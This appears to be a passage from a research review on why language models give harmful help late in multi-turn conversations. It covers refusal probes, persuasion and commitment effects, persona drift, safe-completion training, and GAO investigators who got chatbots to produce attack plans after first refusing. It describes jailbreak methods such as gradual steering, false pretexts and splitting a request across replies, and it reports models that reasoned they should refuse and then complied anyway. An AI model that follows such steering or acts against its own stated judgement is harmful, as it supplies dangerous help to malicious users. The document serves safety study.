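In the museum example, the reply to the third question might begin with a harmless sentence about the workshops that made these objects. The model is most likely to refuse in its first tokens, so by the time it reaches the materials and steps, a refusal is unlikely even if the hidden states register harm.

This can explain why the model finishes a harmful reply, but not why it goes on helping in the next one. The chat template opens every reply with the same marker tokens, so the model gets a new set of first tokens after each user message. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting those markers partway through a reply produces a clear harm signal at the markers, much clearer than at the reply's own tokens, and that the signal gets stronger as the harmful reply gets longer. If this held across turns, a model that had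 just given harmful help should be more likely to refuse a follow-up question, but testing this requires measurements over successive turns.

### Reasoning that notes the violation

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so researchers can compare the two. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the working. In models with weak safety training, the probe's score for harmful requests rose and then plateaued at about the same level as in safer models from the same families. It dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. The safer models showed little or no drop.

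Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. This is stronger evidence than a probe reading alone, because disabling the heads changed the models' behaviour. It also suggests that the models could already refuse these requests but something was preventing them from doing so.

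However, the probe could have learned to detect harm, refusal or both, because its refusal examples came from a collection of harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary chats. The early plateau might therefore show that the model represented the harm without ever being close to refusing.

Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026), in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, made a similar comparison in conversation, using the text of the reasoning instead of hidden states. An attacking model talked to three small reasoning models in 450 dialogues of 15 turns each, which gave 6,750 replies. Three other models judged whether the reasoning and the answer were safe. The dialogues covered five conditions, which differed in what the model was told about monitoring. Adding up the published counts across those conditions gives these shares of replies:

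| Model | Both safe | Unsafe reasoning, safe answer | Safe reasoning, unsafe answer | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 34.7% | 43.8% | 5.5% | 16.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Mini | 49.3% | 40.8% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen-4B-Thinking | 33.2% | 24.3% | 11.7% | 30.8% |

The fourth column shows the failure that this view predicts. In these replies, the model often reasoned that the request broke the rules and that it should refuse, then gave the harmful content anyway. This happened most with Qwen, in up to 13.8% of its replies under one condition.

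Across the three models, about 71% of the unsafe answers followed reasoning in which the model went along with the harmful request, and only about 29% followed safe reasoning. Unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer was about five times as common as safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer.

These figures are rough. Kasu and colleagues tested only one kind of harm, dangerous technical information, and their judges were small models that may have mistaken discussion of harm for approval of it. The replies also aren't independent. Once a model had given an unsafe answer against its own reasoning, it could repeat that answer for the rest of the dialogue, so Qwen's 62 such replies in its worst condition could have come from as few as five dialogues. Written reasoning also doesn't reliably show how a model computes its answer. A model can write "I should refuse" because such sentences are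 common in its training data, even if the sentence has little influence on what it writes next.

### A readable signal and a used one

The same problem affects the evidence from hidden states. He and colleagues built probes that reached about 99% accuracy on Llama 2 7B from the middle layers onwards, but they warn that this isn't evidence that the model relies on the boundary the probes found when it refuses.

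Steering experiments answer part of this objection. Adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse, so the signal can influence behaviour. But researchers choose how much of the direction to add, and a large amount may cause a refusal that the natural signal would not. A better test would be to weaken the natural signal in direct harmful requests and see whether models refuse less often. In the reply inversion test, reversing the direction changed the model's stated judgement of a harmful request, but stating a judgement is a different task from deciding whether to help.

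The signal could also track something related to harm, such as a dangerous topic. Chua and colleagues took their harmful prompts from one public collection and their harmless ones from another, and the two differ in subject and style as well as harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. If the signal mostly tracks topic, it would also appear in an innocent conversation about the history of weapons, and saying that the model "recognised the harm" would overstate what it had detected. The refused harmless requests are some evidence against this, at least for single messages, since many of them mention dangerous-sounding subjects and still registered as harmless.

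Requests hidden in code are a problem for this view even if the signal does track harm. Before the reply, they looked harmless at every layer of Llama, so there was no recognition for the model to act on. Chua and colleagues measured a moderate harm signal during the replies, but their discussion of limitations contradicts this by describing the attack as fully benign to the model both before and during the reply. The signal was weak on either account, and code remained the hardest attack to stop after they trained models to link harm recognition to refusal.

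Hardly any of these attacks were gradual conversations, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested single messages, including ones with persuasive wording or strings of added text. Chua and colleagues analysed three attacks, each of which put the harmful request into a prompt in some form. The study by He and colleagues, by their own account, covers mainly single-message attacks and leaves conversations to future work. Kasu and colleagues did use long conversations, but their attacker pressed for restricted information rather than starting from a harmless topic.

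A gradual conversation could produce any of these patterns. In the museum example, the third question is worded as innocently as a reworded request, so the harm signal might be missing before the reply. But the hidden state at the end of that question also depends on the earlier conversation, including the model's description of the second variant, so the signal might be strong. The harm and refusal signals might also both be normal, but the earlier friendly, helpful replies might strengthen the model's tendency to agree until it outweighs them.

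## The view that the conversation changes the model's behaviour

A model may refuse a request at the start of a chat but answer it later, as GPT-4o often did after gradual steering in the survey by Li and colleagues. On this view, the earlier turns are evidence about what kind of conversation is under way, and the model replies in a way that suits it.

Suppose conversations come in two kinds. In lessons, the assistant answers every question in detail, and in guarded exchanges it declines risky ones. The chance that a model helps with a question u after a history h is then

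P(help) = P(lesson | h) × P(help | lesson, u) + P(guarded | h) × P(help | guarded, u).

Suppose the model helps with a certain dangerous question in 90% of lessons and 2% of guarded exchanges. If a new chat has a 10% chance of being a lesson, the model helps about 11% of the time. Suppose also that a plain question with a detailed answer is three times as likely in a lesson as in a guarded exchange. After two of these, the odds that the chat is a lesson rise from 1:9 to 1:1, and the chance of help rises to 46%. This calculation describes how replies would depend on the earlier conversation, but a real model need not compute anything like it.

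A conversation could change the model's behaviour in at least three ways. The model may learn from examples in its context, stay consistent with its own earlier replies, or drift away from the assistant character its developers trained it to play.

### Examples in the context

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. For instance, a model given a list of English words with French translations will translate the next word. A chat history also consists of requests followed by replies, so a run of helpful answers may work as examples.

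Jordan collects several findings of this kind. Anil and colleagues showed in 2024 that hundreds of example exchanges in the input make a model more likely to give harmful help. Zeming Wei and colleagues (not the team behind *Jailbroken*) found in 2023 that inserting examples of refusals has the opposite effect. In multilingual tests by Singhania and colleagues in 2025, the attack success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. That drop probably overstates the effect of the refusal itself, because models are likely to refuse the most blatant requests at every turn.

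None of this closely matches the museum example, which contains only two earlier replies, both harmless. The model would have to generalise from answering history questions fully to giving dangerous instructions. In a longer conversation that moved gradually towards the harmful topic, each step would be smaller.

### Consistency with earlier replies

People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested this and six other techniques for persuading people on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked the models how to make six regulated substances. For every combination of model, substance and technique, they ran 500 conversations with the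 technique and 500 with a control prompt, for a total of 126,000.

The techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. Commitment, in which the model first answers an easier request of the same kind, raised it the most, from 47% to 83%. An appeal to shared identity raised compliance from 23% to 45%, and a claim that others do the same raised it from 57% to 76%. The other four techniques each added between 7 and 10 percentage points. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each technique.

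In the published examples, only commitment uses an earlier turn, so its 36-point gain is the result relevant to conversations. The other techniques change the wording of a single message. The average gain across all the techniques is 16 points and falls to about 12 without commitment, so the average is mostly evidence about wording.

Even that gain has more than one explanation. The control was the direct request alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of consistency from that of having any earlier exchange. The earlier answer was also an example of the kind of help the user wanted next. According to Jordan, the researchers had scripted that answer, so the model was being consistent with words it hadn't written. Who wrote them may make no difference, because a model has no record of its past replies except the text.

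The effect may depend on whether the text appears as the assistant's reply. In the test of reciprocity, the user's message supplied material about an easier substance, and compliance was only 24% in the control and 31% with the technique. But those prompts also differed from the commitment prompts in other ways, so a cleaner test would place the same passage in the user's turn in half the conversations and in the assistant's turn in the other half.

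Meincke and colleagues also chose substances that the models sometimes refused to discuss and sometimes discussed. Models' answers can shift most on such borderline requests, and an earlier commitment may have much less effect on a request that a model always refuses.

### Drift from the assistant character

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training favours one character, the helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, measured how far models move from that character.

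They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant, they wrote five instructions to play the role and combined them with 240 questions. They averaged the hidden states over the replies that kept to each role, and did the same for replies in the model's normal manner. The Assistant Axis is the average for normal replies minus the mean of the role averages. It closely matched the direction along which the roles varied most, with fantastical characters at one end and reviewers and analysts at the other.

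Lu and colleagues then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

To test whether position on the axis affects safety, the team opened 2,750 conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions. The model gave harmful help more often when its first reply lay further from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful help. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant end but "demon" led to more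 harmful replies.

The researchers then stopped hidden states from moving too far, a method they call activation capping. If h is a hidden state, v the axis and τ the lowest value allowed, they replaced h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

With v of length 1 and τ = 3, a state at 4 on the axis stays there, and a state at 1 moves up to 3. On requests that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The team picked the layers and threshold that did best on these same tests, so the figure may be slightly too high. Still, the intervention changed behaviour, which is better evidence than the correlation.

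Drift fits some failures well, particularly those in conversations with distressed users, where OpenAI has said its safeguards weaken. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots more often failed to balance empathy with ethical guidance as simulated users grew more emotional. But those users were also designed to become more provocative, so their later messages may have been harder to answer well in any context.

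Drift does not explain the museum example well. How-to and technical questions were among the messages that kept models at the assistant end, and the museum conversation consists almost entirely of such questions. A model could answer its third question while fully in character as a helpful assistant.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message, so their data only partly support the slow slide that the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The earlier conversation still has an indirect influence, because users write each message in response to it.

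Code kept Lu and colleagues' models in range for 15 turns, but much longer sessions may be different. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in some of 23 leading models during long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner. However, the drift was mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, which is different from giving dangerous help.

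### A formula for tipping points

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to calculate when a model's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. Their first formula, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), covers a single attention head producing a single reply. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) extends it to a conversation.

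The formula compares the conversation so far with two averages of hidden states, B for a set of desirable phrases and D for a set of undesirable ones. Each passage P in the conversation is also a list of numbers, and its dot product with B or D measures how much the two overlap. In this formula, the model writes whichever kind of content overlaps more with the weighted conversation.

Suppose the model has started with desirable content. A passage P pushes it towards more of the same by P·B − P·D, with a weight of exp(P·B). (This leaves out a scaling constant.) Each new desirable passage adds a push of B·B − B·D, with a weight of exp(B·B). If B·D is larger than B·B, that push is negative, so every acceptable passage brings the undesirable one closer. The turn comes after

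n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B)]

desirable passages, rounded up.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). Their example conversation contains a question at (0.4, −0.3), which appears twice, and two passages of other content. If the other content is at (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, n* is 1. Moving it to (−0.2, −0.2) raises n* to 4. Earlier content can therefore hasten or delay the turn even though the question stays the same.

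The derivation in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) simplifies a great deal. It reduces many layers and attention heads to one effective head and represents all desirable or undesirable answers by the average of six phrases. It also leaves out token positions and the transformations that attention heads learn in training. Six phrases can hardly capture the museum case, in which an acceptable answer and a dangerous one would share most of their vocabulary. The method already has trouble with negation, since "the Earth is not flat" contains nearly the same words as "the Earth is flat".

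The order of the questions is a further difficulty. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that the team got undesirable answers to all of its questions when it asked them in one order and acceptable answers when it asked them in another. The sum in the formula is the same in any order, so order can change the prediction only through the replies that the model adds during the conversation.

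The main test was whether the formula could tell an immediate turn from a delayed one. It was right in 16 of 18 cases on six small models. Johnson and Huo (2026) added a larger model in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, and the formula was right in 19 of 21. They compared this with a coin toss, which is too weak a baseline because always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13 of the earlier 18 cases.

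These tests covered single replies to questions such as whether the Earth is flat, and none of the seven models had refusal training. They show that base models can begin producing undesirable text, but they do not show why a trained refusal fails. For commercial chatbots, Johnson and Huo could only match general features of the formula to rates of harmful replies that a campaign group had published.

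Their largest test did use conversations, drawing on 207,443 chatbot replies from the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The odds of an undesirable reply were 4.7 times higher when a larger share of the earlier conversation was undesirable, which would raise a 20% chance to about 54%. The odds were 2.7 times higher when the user's preceding message was undesirable. Conversation length made no clear difference (a factor of 1.04, with a range of 0.92 to 1.17).

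Johnson and Huo go too far in arguing that only an account like theirs predicts this order of effects. Some conversations concern harmful subjects from start to finish, so undesirable turns will cluster in them whatever the mechanism. Odds ratios also depend on each predictor's units, so the effects of a share of turns, a single message and a length are hard to rank. The clustering was weak, with a correlation of only 0.09 between one reply and the next. The analysis also used labels on messages, not hidden states, so it didn't directly test B against D. The finding on length is the most useful, because it suggests that a conversation's content matters more than its length.

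### Reliability in long conversations

Models also get worse at ordinary tasks as a conversation goes on. Laban and colleagues described in 2025 how models get lost in conversations of several turns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work by Robinette and colleagues, in which several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. It also cites an earlier study by Yan and colleagues, in which models gradually dropped the user's constraints and went back to their default behaviour. One proposed cause is that the opening instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to.

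This could explain why a model stops following a developer's standing instructions. It explains the failure of refusal training less well, because that training changes the model's weights, which stay the same however long the chat becomes. If the model returned to its default behaviour, it might even start refusing again. A model that has lost track of the conversation should also give worse answers, but an attack succeeds only if the answer is helpful. In Li and colleagues' tests, simply repeating a request raised GPT-4o's failure rate only slightly.

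*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the general decline to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. Having a second model rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions recovered much of the lost performance. In the museum example, this would turn the third question into something close to a direct request, which the model might well refuse.

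### When earlier turns make a model more cautious

Jordan tested nine commercial models in August 2026 and found that a harmless opening question made them less compliant. This is the opposite of what we would expect if friendly, helpful exchanges generally wore down a model's caution.

Each of 60 test questions asked for a negative verdict on a class of real institutions, framed as an opinion. Jordan asked it directly, after a harmless factual question about the same institutions, or after a much more extreme version that the model usually refused. With ten tries per question, the models gave the verdict in these shares of conversations:

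| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
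| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points overall, and the drop was statistically significant on seven. The extreme version raised compliance on four Anthropic models and lowered it on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes on the other two were small and could be due to chance.

If Jordan had compared only the last two columns, without direct requests as a baseline, the extreme version would have seemed to raise compliance on all nine models. Studies that compare one kind of conversation only with another can mislead in the same way.

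Jordan also opened with an extreme request on an unrelated subject. This raised compliance on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 and significantly lowered it on five other models. Every model complied more after refusing a request on the same subject than after refusing an unrelated one, so the responses depended on how the two requests were related as well as on the refusal itself.

The 60 questions asked for contested opinions rather than dangerous instructions. For 53 of them, the models' direct refusals were based on what they could know or judge, so the results may not carry over to refusals based on harm. In a smaller test with six models, Jordan used borderline requests from public test sets, most of which asked for something usable. Refusing a larger request first didn't make any model significantly more likely to comply, and compliance on Claude Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. Jordan suggests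 that a model tends to stand by the grounds of its earlier refusal, which can exclude a mild opinion but still cover a smaller portion of the same forbidden instructions.

The conflict with Meincke and colleagues is clearest for GPT-5 mini, because both studies used the same fixed version of the model. In Meincke and colleagues' data, as Jordan reports them, the model's rate of non-refusal rose from 32.7% to 65.8% when it had already answered an easier request. In the other study, its compliance fell by 34.5 points when it had already answered a harmless factual question. A helpful earlier reply can therefore have a large effect in either direction.

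The two results may differ because the earlier replies set different precedents. Meincke and colleagues' earlier answer gave the same type of help that the user wanted next, whereas Jordan's gave a neutral fact, after which a damning opinion may have seemed out of place. This fits the idea that the conversation's history is evidence about the kind of exchange, but it is an explanation after the fact. Since the idea can explain either result, it needs to predict the direction of the effect in advance. Researchers could test it by making the same request for dangerous instructions after a factual question like Jordan's, after an easier request of the same kind, and directly as a baseline.

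The conversation in the museum example could make the model either more or less cautious. The first two questions are harmless and factual, like Jordan's opener, which suggests more caution. But the third is also phrased as a factual question, so the earlier answers set a precedent for answering it.

### Why harm does not override history

The model's dependence on conversation history can explain why the same final request succeeds more often after gradual steering. But a model can respond to history and still refuse to give dangerous help every time. In the example with lessons and guarded exchanges, the chance of help rose to 46% only because the model gave dangerous help in 90% of lessons. If refusal training had cut that rate to 2%, as in guarded exchanges, the chance would be 2% after any history.

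Researchers don't yet know why training lowered one figure and not the other. Perhaps the training data had poor coverage, with no refusal examples in the middle of a lesson. The model may also fail to recognise harm when it comes as the next step in an innocent discussion. Or it may recognise the harm but have a stronger tendency to agree, as He and colleagues observed with reworded requests in Llama 2. Researchers can't distinguish the last two explanations from behaviour alone, so they have to follow the model's hidden states from turn to turn.

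## The view that no single message shows the harm

A harmful answer late in a conversation may sometimes be reasonable, though the other explanations treat it as a mistake that better training could have prevented. If a student or journalist might have asked every question in the conversation, even a model with a perfect concept of harm could only estimate the probability that this user was malicious.

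### One malicious user in 1,000

Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask about a subject is malicious, and that a malicious user is ten times as likely as an honest one to ask a certain series of questions. Before the conversation, the odds of malice are 1 to 999. The questions raise those odds tenfold to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%.

Among a million such users, 1,000 would be malicious. If half of the malicious users and 5% of the honest ones asked this series of questions, that would be 500 malicious users and 49,950 honest ones. Refusing everyone who asked it would turn away about 100 honest users for every malicious one. The other 500 malicious users would ask something else, and more would do so once they learned which questions the model refused.

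Whether refusing is worth that cost depends on how bad the help would be. Let p be the probability that the user is malicious, B the benefit of an answer to an honest user, and H the expected harm of giving it to a malicious one. Answering is better than refusing when

(1 − p)B > pH.

When p is about 1%, the model should answer if H is less than about 100 times B. H counts only the harm the answer adds, so it is small if the user could easily find the same information elsewhere or would probably never act on it. For example, suppose an attack would do a million times as much damage as the answer does good. If the answer raises the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000, H is 100 times B, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

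The model can also give part of an answer. Suppose an overview gives an honest user 60% of the benefit of a full answer and a malicious user 2% of the harm. With B set to 1, the expected values are:

| Harm H | Full answer | Overview | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0 | Full answer |
| 1,000 | −8.9 | 0.40 | 0 | Overview |
| 100,000 | −990 | −19 | 0 | Refusal |

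The numbers are invented, but the overview will be best in some middle range whenever it cuts the harm by a larger share than the benefit. In the bottom row, the model hardly needs to guess the user's purpose, because a full answer would have an expected value of about −99 even at the starting probability of 1 in 1,000, so the model should refuse everyone.

### Harm in the purpose and harm in the content

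Some information, like that in the table's bottom row, is too dangerous to give to any stranger, but other information is ordinary and only the user's purpose makes it harmful. *Hacking with AI* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, gives examples from hacking, where a script or an email that helps an intruder often looks much like one that a normal office worker would want. A model could examine every detail of such an email and find nothing wrong with it.

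Harm can also come from a combination of harmless answers. In their survey, Li and colleagues define an attack's success by a judge's score of an output extracted from the whole interaction. In the simplest case this output is the latest reply, but some attacks assemble it from several replies or from separate chats. Such an attack can succeed even if every reply was acceptable by itself. The model has the evidence it needs to recognize the harm only when all the pieces are in one chat.

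A perfectly calibrated model might treat a direct request and an indirect conversation differently. Suppose a malicious user is 1,000 times as likely as an honest one to ask for something in openly sinister terms. Such a request raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 50%, so a full answer is better than a refusal only if H is less than B. After the series of innocent questions, the limit was about 100 times B. If H is between those limits, a model that has to choose between a full answer and a refusal should refuse the sinister request and answer the innocent questions, even if both answers would contain the same information. A test that counted every such difference as a failure would penalize this model for choosing correctly.

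### OpenAI's move to judging answers

In August 2025, OpenAI described a form of safety training that depends less on guessing the user's purpose. Its earlier policy required a model to refuse any prompt that sought instructions for wrongdoing or looked too much like one that did. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this failed with o3, a refusal-trained reasoning model. They asked it for the same technical details about pyrotechnics in two ways. It answered when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the request began with "tell me how to". The wording was weak evidence about the user and did not change how dangerous the details were.

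With the new method, safe completions, OpenAI judges the answer instead. In the first stage of training, OpenAI adds its written safety policy to a prompt and records how a reasoning model works through the policy and what it replies. It then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and reply without seeing the policy. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

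The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores the reply's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is

r = h × s.

A detailed, dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with h = 0.6 would earn 0.6. Training therefore favours the most useful reply that the policy allows. Offering useful alternatives raises h, so a refusal that includes them can also earn a high reward.

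The policy now prohibits "meaningful facilitation", which means help that would make it materially easier to do harm. For example, a model may outline the well-known methods of car thieves but may not give detailed or targeted instructions. Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often start with a legitimate-sounding pretext and then push a general discussion towards materials, quantities and other specifics. Judging the answer should help when the discussion turns to those specifics. In the museum example, the third reply could describe the technique in general terms and leave out the materials and steps.

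One weakness of the reward is that it can't fall below zero, so a catastrophic answer gets the same reward as any other answer with s = 0. Suppose a detailed answer has a 70% chance of scoring 1 for both safety and helpfulness, and a 30% chance of scoring 0 for safety. Its average reward is 0.7, more than the 0.6 for the overview in the earlier table, no matter how bad the violation would be. The policy therefore has to set a stricter line for the worst harms.

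### What the change achieved

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, whose purpose was unclear, and about equally safe on malicious ones. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was safer than OpenAI's o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though these two models differed in many other ways.

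OpenAI's own policy guided both the training and the automated safety grading, so ratings by outside reviewers who never saw the policy are a useful check. In the controlled comparison on 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The safety gain was small, and the main benefit was that the model could help more without becoming less safe.

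The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A simple attack success rate would not show this improvement, because it counts a vague hint the same as a complete set of instructions.

None of this directly tests indirect conversations. The graders scored only the final reply, and the published results don't separate long conversations from single messages.

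Users who lie about their purpose should gain less under this method, since a claim to be a teacher doesn't make detailed instructions any safer. But they can still gain something. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse even general information to a user who openly states an intent to do harm, so a user who hides that intent can get information that would otherwise be refused. They can also get full answers to requests that are harmful only because of their purpose, such as the request for the ordinary-looking email in the hacking example. And because the reward scores one reply at a time, several replies could each stay within the allowed limit but together give substantial help.

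Other work has moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues point to Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes preferring the more helpful replies among those that comply with its policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals to safe, informative replies, but its own method keeps the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and is meant to make the refusals more constructive.

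### The GAO tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026 and published the results in November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its investigators chose the four most widely used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO identified the platforms only by letter in the published results.

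All four platforms denied requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point. The investigators got around these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and concluded that it was enough to plan and carry out an attack.

In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a blog post about the full report, Brinsa (2026) describes how the investigators turned the chatbots' refusals into help. They posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI and began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-up messages based on each chatbot's answers, and these worked. One company suspended the account, but only after the test had ended.

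GAO's testers may have succeeded partly by giving a false purpose for their requests. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content this way, though it said it could not verify GAO's findings. GAO did not publish its techniques, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from false pretexts, gradual steering or persistence.

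The investigators ran only one test per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). A platform that fails half of such tests would have had an even chance of producing the same result, so the tests can't provide a failure rate or rank the companies. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Brinsa adds that the agency could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time, and that it used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan, not that the attack would succeed. Mascaro notes that the agency's checks found some errors in the plans.

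How much harm the chatbots' help would add is also uncertain. According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. The companies objected that the test had no control group to show what someone could find with a search engine, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). The objection is fair, because H in the earlier calculation includes only the harm the chatbot adds. But it concerns how dangerous the failures were, and the chatbots still gave help they had first refused. The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests.

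In its response, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found that three fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. The other 322 may have been acceptable individually but together supplied much of the plan, as this view would suggest. Or the three bad replies may have contained most of what mattered, in which case the problem may have been a low failure rate over many attempts. We can't tell which from the published figure. OpenAI had introduced safe completions with GPT-5 the year before, so ChatGPT probably had some version of that training when the investigators got their plan.

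### Answers that are harmful on their own

The main reply to the ambiguity view is that, in many recorded failures, the last answer is plainly harmful whoever asked for it. The attack plans, for example, contained specific targets and methods, which an essay or news article about terrorism doesn't need. The investigators' purpose wasn't well hidden either, at least at first, since all four platforms refused their opening prompts.

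An earlier refusal should also affect how a model judges what follows. In the earlier example, an openly sinister request raised the probability of malice to about 50%. If the user then switches to innocent questions in the same chat, that request is still in the history. The model has no good reason to go back to assuming a 1% chance unless the new messages are much more likely to come from an honest user than a malicious one. A malicious user can easily make up an explanation, so an explanation should lower the probability only a little. If the user starts a new chat, the model no longer has the evidence from the first one.

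Ambiguity doesn't explain why a model complies with an explicit request either, such as the one at the end of the gradual approach that Li and colleagues tested. It also doesn't explain the replies in Kasu and colleagues' dialogues where a model reasoned that it should refuse and then helped anyway.

The excuse that no single message shows the harm is much stronger for ordinary scripts and emails, general explanations of a dangerous subject, and pieces of a plan spread across separate chats. Helping in these cases may be the right choice given the available evidence, even if a few users misuse the result. More refusal training could reduce that misuse only by also turning away many honest users. Some of the successes in attack studies are probably cases like these, because lenient judges sometimes count a general explanation as harmful help. Researchers could estimate how many by showing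 experts only the final reply and asking whether it would be safe to publish.

A plan split into pieces within a single chat is a harder case. Each reply may pass that test, but the model has all the earlier messages and could detect what the replies add up to, even if the user's purpose remains uncertain. If together they amount to instructions that the model would refuse to give anyone, it should withhold the piece that completes them. A model that gives the last piece has missed something it could have detected, and a filter that checks one reply at a time might miss it too.

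Whether the third reply in the museum example is a failure depends on why the developer wanted the model to refuse. If the materials and steps are too dangerous to give to any stranger, the reply is a failure. If they are only moderately risky and the direct request was suspicious mainly because of its wording, answering the curious visitor could be correct, although an overview would often be better.

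## Does the model still register harm late in a conversation?

The competing explanations predict different hidden states when a model gives harmful help. If the model recognises harm but doesn't act on it, its hidden states should still contain a harm signal at the last turn. If it reacts only to how requests look, or if a gradual change of topic keeps each request looking innocent, the signal should be weak or missing.

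Two studies have measured this in conversations, with nearly opposite results. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe rated harmful replies as more harmless when more of the conversation came before them. Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as they went on.

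### Harmful replies that a probe labels harmless

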